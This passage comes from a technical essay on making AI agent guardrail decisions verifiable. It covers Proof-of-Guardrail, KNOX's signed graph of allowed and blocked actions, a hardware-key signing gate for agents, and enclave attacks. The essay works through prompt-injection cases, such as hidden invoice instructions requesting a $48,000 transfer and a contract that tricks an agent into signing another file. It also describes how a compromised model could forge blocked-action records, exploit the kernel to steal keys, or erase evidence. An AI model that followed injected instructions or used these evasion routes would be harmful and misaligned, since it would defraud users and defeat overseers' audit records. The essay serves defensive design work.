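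The wrapper may have flaws of its own. The measurement does not cover the agent, and an agent that could run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. Jin therefore assumes in *ClawGuard*, a post introducing the prototype, that no such commands run there. The paper suggests restricting the private agent to material that cannot execute, such as prompts. That helps, but a prompt can still direct the model to use any tool the wrapper provides, so the tools must be chosen just as carefully. The restriction also matters if the model is compromised, because an attacker who controls its outputs could exploit the same flaw without the developer's knowledge.

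Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails and wrappers that shared benchmarks and adversarial testing have established as best practice. Brown (2026), in *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*, argues that the presence of a guardrail is a fact about a system's architecture, and that showing it works takes independent tests under realistic conditions. Brown runs a company that sells such testing, but the numbers above support the argument.

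The problem is smaller for a fixed rule, because anyone who reads the wrapper's code can check without a benchmark whether it correctly compares a payment with 10,000 dollars. But the gate may still lack information that matters. *Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proves that attestation can confirm a computation on the data a system had but cannot show that those data were sufficient. The proof is simple because it assumes that some relevant fact lies outside the attested data, but this situation is common. For example, if a thief has replaced a supplier's account number on an invoice for 9,000 dollars, the gate approves the payment because it is under the limit, and the attestation report is still accurate.

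### The blocked payment

Suppose the company from the payment example runs its agent under Proof-of-Guardrail and puts the 10,000-dollar limit in the wrapper. The wrapper blocks the 48,000-dollar transfer, and the agent then writes a response. Only two of the payment record's seven fields have counterparts in the attestation report for that response.

| Field in the payment record | Counterpart in the attestation report |
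|---|---|
| Action hash | None; the commitment covers the user's input and the response |
| Policy hash | The measurement, if the limit is part of the wrapper's code or configuration |
| Verdict | None |
| Reason | None |
| Time | Time at which the platform created the report |
| Sequence number | None |
| Previous record's hash | None |

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) lists three things that an outsider should be able to determine later: which policy fired, whether the declared guardrail executed, and which person or service was responsible for the decision. Proof-of-Guardrail establishes the second. If the wrapper has no flaws, the user can conclude that any tool call behind the response went through it. The attestation doesn't show whether the agent requested a transfer or whether the wrapper blocked one.

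The response might mention the block, but the model wrote the response, so that mention is no more reliable than a log the model controls. A guardrail that checks for toxic language would not flag a response for falsely reporting a block, and the attestation report would still pass verification.

The wrapper could instead write the seven-field record itself and put its hash, r₂₃₁₇, into the attestation report in place of *d*. The hash would fit because SHA-256 output takes 32 bytes. The measurement would then identify the code that wrote the record, and none of the wording would come from the model. Jin and colleagues do not build this version, but at the measured speed each report would add about a tenth of a second.

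Proof-of-Guardrail would still leave the developer in control of delivery. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer usually relays messages between the user and the agent, for instance through the developer's own account on a chat service. If the company deletes the response about the blocked transfer together with its proof, the customer receives nothing, as if the network had failed. The company could also run the request again and forward a more convenient response with its own valid proof. A customer who insists on a proof for every response can reject an unproved one but cannot find out which response it replaced.

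Later proofs do not reveal that an earlier one was deleted, because no sequence number or hash links them. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), which describes a signed ledger of authorisation decisions, warns that every record in a set can verify even when others are missing, and reports that its own system once had this problem. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) instead have the enclave record a whole run, including blocked actions, in one signed graph.

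## KNOX, a signed graph of allowed and blocked actions

KNOX is a research prototype from the Vector Institute and the University of Waterloo in Canada. Duddu and colleagues built it for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of AI systems that have not yet reached the market. Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. After a trial, the supervising authority gives the company an exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities the company completed successfully. The company can use both documents to show that it complies with the Act.

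Article 57 does not mention enclaves or signatures. The Act leaves the detailed rules to the European Commission, which published a draft in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Duddu and colleagues infer from the authority's reporting duties that it needs evidence a company cannot alter. They also want several authorities to be able to check the same evidence independently, because the Act calls for cross-border cooperation. A KNOX graph could support an exit report but not replace it, because only the authority can issue the report.

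### The manifest and the monitor

KNOX divides the agent into two language models. The planner reads the user's prompt and lists the tool calls the task should need. The executor then carries out the task, reading emails, web pages and other outside material that may contain hidden instructions. Those instructions cannot change the plan because the planner has finished before the executor reads them.

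The plan goes into a policy manifest, together with rules called guards. KNOX's gate, the monitor, receives every tool call from the executor and applies the guards that cover it:

- The trajectory guard compares the hash of the requested call with the hash of the next call in the plan. The tool, its parameters and its position must all match.
- The system-call guard limits what the executor can ask of the operating system, such as opening a file or starting a program, to what the planned tools need.
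- The stop guard ends the run after a timeout, at a resource limit or on an outside signal.
- The regulation guard asks another language model, the judge, whether a disclosure complies with the EU's data protection law (GDPR) or the US health privacy law (HIPAA).

The monitor reduces each action to five elements for the judge: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the reason for sending it. Duddu and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the recipient is a marketing firm instead, the legal outcome changes even though the other four elements stay the same.

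Suppose a user asks the agent from the payment example to read invoice 118 and email the accounts department. The plan contains two calls, one for each task. Hidden instructions in the invoice make the executor request a transfer of $48,000. The next call in the plan is the email, so the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the transfer. The executor can still send the email afterwards.

Exact matching is stricter than a 10,000-dollar limit because it would also stop a 9,000-dollar payment to a thief's account, if the user had named the right account in the prompt. But if the user only writes "pay the invoice in my inbox", the planner does not have the amount or the payee until someone opens the invoice. The sample manifest from Duddu and colleagues fixes the recipient of an email but not its text. They do not explain how the monitor would match a parameter that depends on the result of an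 earlier call.

### Chaining the nodes

The monitor records the run as a graph. Each requested call becomes a node that holds the expected call, the requested call and both hashes. The monitor attaches a node for each check. If every check passes, the tool runs and its output becomes another node. If a check fails, the monitor attaches a "blocked" node to that check and the tool does not run.

KNOX also signs a statement about each check, as its version of a blocked-action record. The statement covers the requested call, the expected call, the guards, the verdict and the hash of the check node. The graph supplies the reason, the sequence number and the link to earlier entries, so only the time is missing from the payment record's seven fields.

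To link the nodes, KNOX first hashes the content of node *i*:

m_i = H(payload_i)

It then combines this hash with the node's sequence number and the previous chain value, where ‖ means joining data end to end:

c_i = H( c_(i−1) ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i )

The chain starts from c₀, the hash of an empty input, and its last value, c_N, is called the head. If we simplify to one node per call, the invoice run gives a chain of three nodes.

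| Node | Requested call | Verdict | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 118 | Allow | c₁ = H(c₀ ‖ 1 ‖ m₁) |
| 2 | Transfer 48,000 dollars | Block | c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ 2 ‖ m₂) |
| 3 | Email the accounts department | Allow | c₃ = H(c₂ ‖ 3 ‖ m₃) |

If someone deletes node 2, a reader who recomputes the chain goes straight from c₁ to the email and gets H(c₁ ‖ 3 ‖ m₃). This differs from c₃, and the numbering jumps from 1 to 3. Renumbering the email as node 2 fixes the numbering but gives H(c₁ ‖ 2 ‖ m₃), which also differs from c₃. To hide the deletion, the person would also have to replace the head. KNOX prevents this by putting the head into an attestation report.

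The chain fixes the content and order of the nodes, but the graph can branch because a planner can split a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. KNOX computes a second hash, the structure root *s*, over each node's type, the node it is attached to and the set of branches the planner started. If someone moved the blocked transfer to another sub-agent's branch to shift the blame, *s* would change. Duddu and colleagues do not give an exact formula for *s*.

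### One report to certify the key

When KNOX starts, it creates a key pair inside the enclave. The private key signs the statements about individual nodes. At the end of the run, KNOX requests one attestation report over

H( c_N, s, pk )

where pk is the public key. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, an earlier system by a team that included Duddu, describe how Intel's hardware produces such a report. The processor takes the enclave's measurement and the data to be certified, and adds a tag computed with a secret of its own. The host, which is the software running the physical machine, passes the result to a special enclave called the quoting enclave. That enclave checks the tag and signs the report, which Intel calls a quote. The host could withhold the data on the way, but if it changed them the tag would no longer match.

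To check the blocked transfer, a reader first uses Intel's certificate to verify the quote. The quote ties pk to KNOX's code, and the reader then uses pk to verify the signature on the failed check. The company does not need to register pk with anyone beforehand.

This arrangement saves time because an attestation report takes about 4 milliseconds and an ordinary signature about 0.1. For a run with 100 checks, one report and 100 signatures take about 14 milliseconds, compared with about 400 for a separate report on each check.

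A regulator, or anyone else with the graph and the report, can then verify the run offline in five steps:

1. Check the signatures on Intel's quote and on a similar report from the Nvidia graphics processor that ran the models, and confirm that the quote contains the recomputed head and structure root.
2. Rehash every node and recompute the chain in order.
3. Confirm that the hash of each model's weights matches the claimed planner, executor or judge.
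4. Recompute the hashes of the calls and guards from the manifest. Every allowed call must match the plan at its position, and every failed check must have a blocked node.
5. Confirm that each check belongs to the right call and that every sub-task has exactly one branch.

The deleted transfer would fail the first two steps. Step 4 covers mistakes by the monitor itself. The node holds both the expected and the requested call, so the regulator can repeat the comparison instead of relying on the monitor's verdict. The regulator never receives the model weights, which a company may want to keep secret.

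As with Proof-of-Guardrail, the reader also has to compare the measurement in the quote with the one expected for KNOX, but a match does not show when the run took place. In PAL\*M, the requester can send a challenge, a fresh value that shows the report is new. KNOX's final report takes no such value as input, so a company could answer a request for a new trial with last month's run of the same prompt.

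### Tests on 400 flows

Duddu and colleagues took their tools from InjecAgent, a benchmark for hidden-instruction attacks. InjecAgent describes 333 tools in 40 toolkits, such as Gmail, Amazon and Slack, but doesn't implement them, so the researchers turned each description into a function that returns a placeholder answer. They prepared 400 test cases, called flows, with ten for each toolkit. Half of the flows for the trajectory, system-call and stop guards should have been blocked. The regulation guard had 150 flows, in which the executor read data and then sent it to an outside recipient. The disclosure was lawful in 75 flows and unlawful in the other 75, because of either the recipient or a lack of consent.

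The KNOX experiments ran the flows singly and in groups of up to six tasks, with one to six sub-agents. The executor was Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B or Ministral-3-14B. Qwen3.5-9B was the planner, and a separate copy of it was the judge.

The trajectory and stop guards made no mistakes, and neither did the system-call guard on calls that passed through the monitor. This confirms that the software works as designed, but a perfect score was to be expected, since these guards apply fixed rules and the tests counted only attempts to leave the plan. Because the tests used placeholder answers, they also could not measure how often a useful agent would need to leave its plan for harmless reasons.

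The judge did make mistakes.

| Executor | Unlawful disclosures blocked | Lawful disclosures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81.8% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 100% | 90% |

The same judge produced all three rows. The results may differ because each executor writes its own disclosures, and because Duddu and colleagues scored only the flows in which the executor sent protected data. With Gemma-3-12B, nearly one in five unlawful disclosures went through, although they conclude that the monitor prevents any deviation with every model. Each of those disclosures would appear in the graph as an allowed action with a valid signature. A regulator can test the judge separately on known cases, as Duddu and colleagues recommend, but cannot determine whether an individual verdict is correct by recomputing a hash.

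Duddu and colleagues ran another 100 cases for system calls. In some of them, the forbidden call came from inside a tool that was already running, where the monitor cannot detect it. With the monitor alone, 74% of the violations failed. The monitor stopped every call it could detect, and 48% of the hidden calls also failed, which implies that the set contained 50 of each. They call the 48% a baseline and do not explain why those calls failed. Once they added restrictions in the operating system, all 100 violations failed.

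It is unclear whether the extra blocks leave a record. Duddu and colleagues write that the graph records every system call, allowed or blocked, but also that the monitor cannot see inside a running tool. None of the seven signed statements they define covers a refusal by the operating system. If those refusals are missing, the record makes the agent look better behaved than it was.

The KNOX paper proposes that regulators use the share of blocked actions to decide whether an agent is ready for the market. That share would also include harmless departures from the plan, and a company could distort it with staged requests.

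With all four guards active, KNOX's overhead from building and hashing the graph, signing, and producing the report was at most 0.42% of a run's time. The highest figure across all the tests was 0.7%, and building the graph usually took longer than producing the report. Proof-of-Guardrail's average overhead of 34% measures something different. Duddu and colleagues compared KNOX with a run already inside an enclave, and cite other benchmarks in which the enclave's own overhead was below 7%. They also excluded the judge's computing time.

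### What separates the executor from the key

KNOX runs in a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. Intel's TDX protects the machine's memory from the host. The planner, executor, monitor and signing key are all inside it. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that such a machine has no built-in barrier between its programs to contain a compromised agent.

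In KNOX, the barrier is the guest kernel, the core of the operating system inside the virtual machine. It applies three Linux mechanisms to the executor before any tool runs. Seccomp rejects system calls by number, including the one a debugger uses to read another program's memory, unless a planned tool requires them. Landlock restricts which files the executor can open, and resource limits cap how many processes it can start and how large its files can grow. If a task never uses a terminal, the executor cannot start a new program.

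These filters make it hard for the executor to reach the key, but they depend on a kernel that the executor calls constantly. If a task needs a terminal, the executor can run commands. The sample manifest also gives it access to /proc, a directory through which Linux can expose a program's memory to other programs with sufficient rights. Duddu and colleagues do not specify the executor's rights there.

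If the executor exploited a flaw in the guest kernel, it could read the signing key, sign a record of a check that never took place, and add it to the graph before KNOX requested the final report. The measurement would not change, because it covers only the code loaded at launch, so the false record could pass all five verification steps. This counts as a failure of key isolation in the bound on forgery.

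Duddu and colleagues assume an adversary who can manipulate only the outside material that the executor reads. This assumption limits only how an attack begins. If a web page contains instructions to run an exploit in the terminal, the executor could follow them. Their security argument therefore also depends on a guest kernel that can withstand attacks by the executor.

Other designs place the barrier elsewhere. Bodea and colleagues describe Omega, a research system that also puts agents and their monitor in one confidential virtual machine. It uses privilege levels built into AMD processors to stop an agent from reading the monitor's memory. *Airlock* keeps its gate and log in a second confidential virtual machine and assumes that the agent may control the kernel of the first, but it needs extensions to the platform's firmware. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine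 and keeps the signing program and its key on the host. This protects only against the agent, since whoever controls the host also controls the key.

| System | Location of the monitor and log | Barrier between them and the agent | Host trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNOX | Agent's virtual machine | Guest kernel | No |
| Omega | Agent's virtual machine | Processor privilege levels | No |
| *Airlock* | Second confidential virtual machine | Processor and firmware | No |
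| *Tracekit Box* | Host | Edge of the agent's virtual machine | Yes |

Omega and *Airlock* are better for a regulator who distrusts both the company and its agent. KNOX could use either barrier without changing its graph. All three designs that assume an untrusted host still rely on the processor, and KNOX's threat model excludes physical attacks, including those that read secrets from the memory bus.

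A regulator also cannot confirm from KNOX's report that the kernel filters were in place. The report covers the kernel and startup files, but KNOX derives the filters anew for each prompt. The manifest shows which filters KNOX should have installed. If the measured code includes the part that installs them, a regulator can read that code and infer that it installed them. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator cannot verify this from the report alone, although they later write that a verifier can confirm offline that the kernel enforced the policy. They suggest adding a hash of the installed filters to one of the processor's measurement registers so that the report would include the hash.

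The planner is a further weak point. Duddu and colleagues assume that the planner and executor are standard open-weight models from trusted sources, but a regulatory trial will often involve a company's own new model. A planner could be trained to put the 48,000-dollar transfer into the plan. The executor's request would then match the plan, so the monitor would allow it and the graph would pass verification. A regulator would notice only by comparing the plan with the user's prompt.

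### Runs that end early

After a timeout or a stop signal, KNOX's monitor adds a signed "interrupt" node, which shows where the run ended and that the pending action did not happen. But if the process crashes, runs out of memory or is killed by the host, KNOX discards everything it held in memory for that run, including signatures it had already made.

The host is untrusted in this design, but it can kill the virtual machine at any time. Anyone who controls the host can erase the record of a blocked transfer by killing the machine before the final report. They cannot read the enclave's memory to learn that a block has occurred, but Duddu and colleagues note that the timing of an agent's work can reveal which tools it calls.

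Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, call a similar method a crash attack. The attacker deletes log entries and then crashes the machine, so the log looks as it would after a power failure. With KNOX the attacker can skip the deletion, because the crash removes the evidence.

Omega reduces this risk by writing encrypted log entries to disk during the run, each with a number from a trusted counter. The entries survive a crash, and the counter reveals if the host restores an older copy of the log.

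Duddu and colleagues would accept an unfinished graph as a partial record if its chain is consistent, even without an attestation report. This standard is too lenient because, as they say, anyone can compute a consistent chain. The signatures on the nodes don't help, since only the final report certifies the key that made them. A company could therefore fabricate an unfinished run on an ordinary laptop.

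A small change would make partial records useful. KNOX already requests a separate attestation report for the manifest before the run starts, but as defined, that report covers the prompt, the rules and the plan but not the public key. If it included the key, and the monitor sent each node to the regulator as soon as it was signed, the regulator could check the nodes as they arrived. The regulator would then still have the record of the blocked transfer if a crash came just after it.

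## A hardware key that the agent can ask to use

In KNOX, the executor would have to break through the guest kernel to misuse the signing key. Other operators deliberately give their agents access to a signing tool so that the agents can sign code changes, documents and software releases. If the tool's key sits in an HSM or TPM, the agent cannot copy it, but may be able to have the device sign anything it submits. A device that signs whatever a caller submits is called a signing oracle, and it lets the caller misuse the key without copying it.

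An agent with a signing tool can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on someone else's behalf. Suppose a manager asks an agent to read a supplier's contract and sign it, but the contract contains hidden instructions to sign a different file. The agent has a valid session, so the chip puts a correct signature on the wrong document. In the bound on forgery, this counts as a failure of key isolation, even though the key never left the chip.

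In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) describe a research prototype meant to prevent this, from a Huawei laboratory in Helsinki. They argue that putting the key in hardware only changes the attacker's task from reading the key to persuading the agent to use it.

### Five layers in front of the key

The prototype's gate, called the Agent Kernel, stands between the agent and the device. A signing request has to pass five layers:

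1. **Identity.** The operator registers the agent and the key store in advance, and an unregistered program cannot open a session.
2. **Session.** Each conversation gets an encrypted token with the user's exact prompt, an expiry time and a maximum number of signatures.
3. **Fixed rules.** The gate checks the requested tool, the remaining quota, the payload commitment and whether material from outside has entered the session.
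4. **Judgement.** A language model compares the request with the user's prompt, and doubtful cases go to a person.
5. **Hardware.** The device signs and returns only the signature.

The payload commitment provides the strongest protection. Before the agent reads any outside content, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the document the agent is supposed to sign and registers it with the gate. The agent has no tool for registering hashes, so hidden instructions cannot make it register a different one. When the agent later requests a signature, the gate hashes the submitted payload and compares the result with the registered hash. If they differ, the gate rejects the request in less than a millisecond. The comparison does not depend on the model's reasoning or output, so an attacker cannot change the result by persuading the model.

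The gate holds one commitment at a time, and a new one replaces the old. Sambrook and Sovio rejected a list of approved hashes because an attacker could use a leftover entry to swap one approved document for another.

KNOX's planner relies on the same timing. A payload commitment is stricter because it fixes every byte, but the operator has to know the content in advance. For example, an operator can register the hash of a software patch they have already reviewed, but not of a bug fix that an agent has yet to write. For requests without a commitment, the gate prompts a person to approve the signature, unless the judge has already blocked it. Sambrook and Sovio do not base their guarantee on the judge because it is unreliable against an attacker who adapts to it.

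### What the attack tests measured

Sambrook and Sovio took the wording of their attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for hidden-instruction attacks. They combined three signing tasks with four attacker goals and ran each combination four times on each of three models, for 144 runs with the full system and 144 without it. The system prompt told the models to follow all instructions without refusing, so the success rates are for unusually obedient models.

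| Attacker's goal | Key without the full system | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute document | Emulated HSM | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Sign another file before the user's task | Emulated HSM | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Reveal the private key | Ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Total | – | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

The 18.1% combines two set-ups. In 108 runs, Sambrook and Sovio kept the key in the emulated HSM and turned off the other layers. The attacker got a signature in 18 of them, or 16.7%, which is direct evidence that protecting the key does not stop a confused deputy. In the other 36 runs, the key was in an ordinary file that the agent could read. The full system had no such file, so that attack could not succeed against it.

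The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B signed a substitute document in 11 of 24 runs but never revealed the key, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed a substitute in 1 of 24 and revealed the key in 6 of 12. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, followed the hidden instructions in only 1 of 48 runs, and Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the total.

The zero success rate for substitute documents was also predictable. The operator had registered the correct hash in every protected run, so an attack could succeed only through a bug in the gate. If the models tried to sign the wrong file as often as they did without protection, the hash comparison had to stop about 18 attempts in 108 runs. The tests are a useful check of the software, but they cover only the case where the operator knows exactly what the agent should sign.

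The same comparison worked when the attack came through a tool's description instead of a document. Three such attacks succeeded in 17 of 27 runs without the layers and in none with a commitment. With the system in place, the models also completed all 20 of the harmless tasks they attempted.

Human approval is harder to assess from these experiments. In 60 runs without a commitment, attacks succeeded 56 times with the layers off and never with the approval rule on, but no person took part. Each blocked request timed out, and in a harmless task of the same kind the test software approved the request automatically. Nobody measured whether an employee would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that people who receive many requests may start approving them without looking, and their prototype does not limit how many it sends.

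### Speed and the unsigned log

The attack tests used SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM but offers no physical protection. Sambrook and Sovio also ran their integration tests successfully on a real Infineon TPM, but did not repeat the attacks on it. That is reasonable because the gate checks requests before they reach the device. The choice of device does, however, greatly affect speed.

| Time per signing request | SoftHSM | TPM |
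|---|---|---|
| One request, without the judge | 10 ms | 350 ms |
| One request, with the judge | 1,069 ms | 1,409 ms |
| Average with 20 agents at once, without the judge | 169 ms | 31,086 ms |

With 20 agents sharing the TPM, 67 of 100 signing calls failed. The chip was so slow that requests were still waiting when sessions expired after 300 seconds. Sambrook and Sovio recommend the system for occasional, valuable signatures, but a gate that records every blocked action may need far more signatures.

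The prototype keeps an ordinary application log, without signatures or a hash chain. Sambrook and Sovio advise adding such protection in production systems. In the sequence they describe, a request that the judge blocks never reaches the step that writes the log entry. The system therefore controls what the agent signs but does not produce trustworthy evidence of the requests it blocks.

A payload commitment could not protect a blocked-action record. The record includes the hash of the blocked request, which nobody can compute until the model writes that request, so the record's own hash can't be registered in advance. The gate's signing key needs other safeguards, and a 2011 break-in shows what can happen without them.

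### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates linking public keys to websites. Browsers trusted its signatures, so anyone with a false DigiNotar certificate could impersonate a site. The company kept its signing keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). *Black Tulip* (2012), the security company Fox-IT's final report on the break-in, explains how an intruder was still able to use them.

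Normally, DigiNotar's staff approved a certificate request under a two-person rule, then sent it to one of eight certificate servers, where software had the HSM sign it automatically. The HSM had no part in the two-person check. Before the HSM could use a key, an employee had to activate it with a smartcard and a PIN, but several keys stayed active because the servers regularly used them to sign lists of revoked certificates.

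The intruder reached the part of the network that held the servers on 1 July 2011, gained administrator rights and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. According to Fox-IT, key material could not leave the HSM unencrypted, but the intruder could issue certificates without extracting it, by controlling a server while a key was active in the HSM.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, 446 from one server and 85 from another. The true number is unknown, because the investigators recognised these certificates by their unusual names and could have missed false ones with ordinary names. The logs were also on the compromised servers, and the intruder had deleted database records. One false certificate, for Google's domains, was used to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran.

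DigiNotar's software signed blocks of its own log, but the signatures were not enough to establish what had happened. The log files from the server for government certificates passed the integrity check even though someone had switched off the logging service there for about eight hours on 2 July. DigiNotar first noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with separate office records.

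The break-in also made genuine certificates unreliable. The intruder could have issued backdated certificates that looked almost identical to real ones, so signatures from before the attack no longer proved much. Fox-IT could rule out only the keys for retail payments, because their smartcard had reportedly been in a vault throughout. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

A gate's records could lose their value in the same way. If a compromised model had access to the signer for a month, an auditor could trust older records only with outside evidence of their age, such as a copy of the chain's latest hash saved before that month.

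### A key that refuses some messages

One remedy is to limit what a key can sign. The makers of TPMs faced this problem because a TPM signs both its own attestation statements, for example about the software a computer loaded at startup, and data from outside. If one key could sign both without restriction, malicious software could write a false attestation statement, submit it as ordinary data and get a valid signature. O'Reilly's *Conventional Security Services* explains that first-generation TPMs blocked general signing with their identity keys for this reason.

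The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, the industry specification that defines a TPM's commands, allows a more flexible solution called a restricted signing key. This key can sign outside data only if the TPM itself has hashed it. The rule is meant to prevent forged attestation data, according to the specification's text quoted in the documentation for Botan, a cryptographic library.

The protection depends on a four-byte marker at the start of every statement that the TPM generates. The source code of iPXE, a program for starting computers over a network, gives the marker as 0xff544347, which is the byte 0xff followed by the letters "TCG". Signing outside data with a restricted key then takes four steps:

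1. The caller sends the full data to the TPM.
2. The TPM hashes the data and checks whether they begin with the marker.
3. If they do not, the TPM returns the hash with a ticket, which confirms that the hash is safe to sign.
4. The caller submits the hash and the ticket, and the TPM signs.

If the data begin with the marker, the caller gets no valid ticket and the restricted key will not sign. Debian's *tpm2_sign(1)*, the manual for a common signing tool, describes both conditions the ticket must confirm. The caller cannot skip the first step by sending a finished hash, because a hash does not reveal how its input began. A newer Debian version of the manual states that the tool's option for finished hashes does not work with restricted keys.

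If a signed message starts with the marker, a reader can therefore conclude that the TPM generated the message. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) also requires a restricted signing key to have a fixed signature scheme, so callers cannot pick a different one for each message.

A restricted key alone does not solve the gate's problem, because the TPM treats a blocked-action record as outside data. If a compromised model could use the key, it could submit a false record that did not begin with the marker, get a ticket for it, and then get it signed. The gate's records need the same kind of protection that the TPM gives its own.

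### A safer signer for the payment record

In the payment example, the gate sends the HSM a finished hash, r₂₃₁₇. The HSM receives only 32 bytes, which could equally represent a contract or a software release. Suppose the company also gives its agent a document-signing tool that uses the same key. The compromised model invents a request to transfer 95,000 dollars and writes a file, in the format of record 2318, stating that the gate blocked the request. It then submits the file to the signing tool. The tool hashes the file, the HSM signs the hash, and the false record passes the signature check.

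The model would need the hash r₂₃₁₇ to link its record into the chain. Some designs provide such a hash. For example, the broker in *Names Are Not Objects* returns one to the agent's side in its receipts. Once the real gate issues its own record 2318, two validly signed records have the same number. A reader who sees both knows something is wrong but cannot tell from the signatures which is genuine.

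A separate key prevents this attack. The gate's key should sign only records of the gate's decisions, and every such record should begin with a fixed label:

r₂₃₁₇ = H( enc( "gate-decision-v1", a, p, verdict, reason, time, 2317, r₂₃₁₆ ) )

The label serves the same purpose as the TPM's marker. It prevents anyone from presenting a signature on a gate decision as a signature on another kind of document. It also gives some protection if an operator later reuses the key by mistake, but only if the signer receives full messages and rejects any outside message that starts with the label.

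Only the gate should be able to reach the signer. Sambrook and Sovio show how easily an operator can create a second route by accident. One line of configuration lets OpenSSH, a standard program for secure connections, use the hardware key directly. Git, the tool programmers use to save code changes, can then obtain signatures without passing through the first four layers. If the agent can run commands on that machine, it can do the same. Sambrook and Sovio therefore advise operators to use separate keys for people and agents and to keep this configuration off machines an agent can reach. The payment company would also have to protect the HSM's PIN. If the PIN were in a file the agent could read, the HSM could become a signing oracle for the model.

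The signer should also build the record itself instead of accepting a finished hash. DigiNotar's HSM signed requests from the certificate servers without checking that two employees had approved them. For the payment record, a safer signer would work as follows:

1. The gate sends the signer the full transfer request and the policy text.
2. The signer hashes both, compares 48,000 dollars with the limit of 10,000, and fills in the verdict and the reason.
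3. It adds the time from its own clock, the next sequence number and the previous record's hash.
4. It encodes the fields with the label, hashes the result and signs it.

The signer could be a small program in an enclave, or code inside the HSM if the device can run it. The caller then could not control the verdict, the time or the sequence number. If a faulty gate blocked a legitimate payment of 9,000 dollars, the gate could not get a signed record that the amount was over the limit. The signer would have to get the policy's hash from the operator in advance, or the caller could submit a false policy with a lower limit.

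Even this signer cannot distinguish an invented transfer request from a real one, so its checks do not replace the rule that only the gate may send it requests.

Speed could still be a problem. The TPM in Sambrook and Sovio's tests took 350 milliseconds per request, so it could sign about three records per second, and a compromised model could send forbidden requests much faster. Instead of signing every record, the signer could sign the latest hash in the chain once per second. Each new record would then be unprotected until the next signature, as with the epochs in *Audita*.

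## When the hardware does not keep the key secret

A signer that builds its own records still depends on the hardware that holds its key. The bound on forgery has a single term for the failure of key isolation, and that term combines six conditions:

1. The device generates the key internally and never exports it.
2. Only the measured code can use the key.
3. The maker's root secrets and certificates are sound.
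4. The machine runs firmware that fixes the known flaws.
5. No side channel, such as timing or electromagnetic emissions, leaks the key.
6. Nobody with a motive to forge records can physically reach the device.

In an enclave, the conditions apply to both the gate's signing key and the attestation key, which the maker certifies and the processor uses to sign reports. A thief who has the gate's key can forge that gate's records, and one who has the attestation key can certify a new key as belonging to any gate.

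### Attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory so that someone who taps the connection to the memory modules learns nothing useful. In October 2025, researchers publicised three attacks on this connection: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot, and are designed for an attacker who also controls the server's ordinary software.

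The attacks exploit the fact that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An observer cannot read a value but can recognise it when it recurs, and some calculations with a secret key repeat values in a pattern that depends on the key. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. Server enclaves dropped this, which allowed them to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

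WireTap worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*, and SecurityWeek puts the cost of the interposer at under 1,000 dollars. The Battering RAM interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. It redirects memory addresses, which let the researchers read and change the protected memory of an Intel enclave.

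TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, again for under 1,000 dollars. An earlier study had estimated that such a set-up would cost about 170,000 dollars. On fully updated Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. They could then create attestation keys and sign reports for programs that ran outside any enclave. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. The same attack could extract the key of a gate that signed its records with OpenSSL in such a machine.

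*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a forgery that needs no stolen key. An interposer built from $159 worth of parts drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel's TDX, this let the researchers start a virtual machine with any software they liked and replace its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A company could use this attack to run a modified gate that records refusals that never happened, while the report identifies the unmodified gate.

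Intel offers an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks to memory, and recommends it as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM (Intel, 2025). De Meulemeester and colleagues find that this mode would keep an attacker from tampering with someone else's virtual machine but would not prevent the false measurement, because the attacker's own machine uses its own encryption key. The false measurement is the greater danger for someone who relies on a gate's records.

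### Attacks from the host's software

Other attacks in 2026 targeted AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects confidential virtual machines from the host. They relied on control of the host's software or firmware and needed no interposer.

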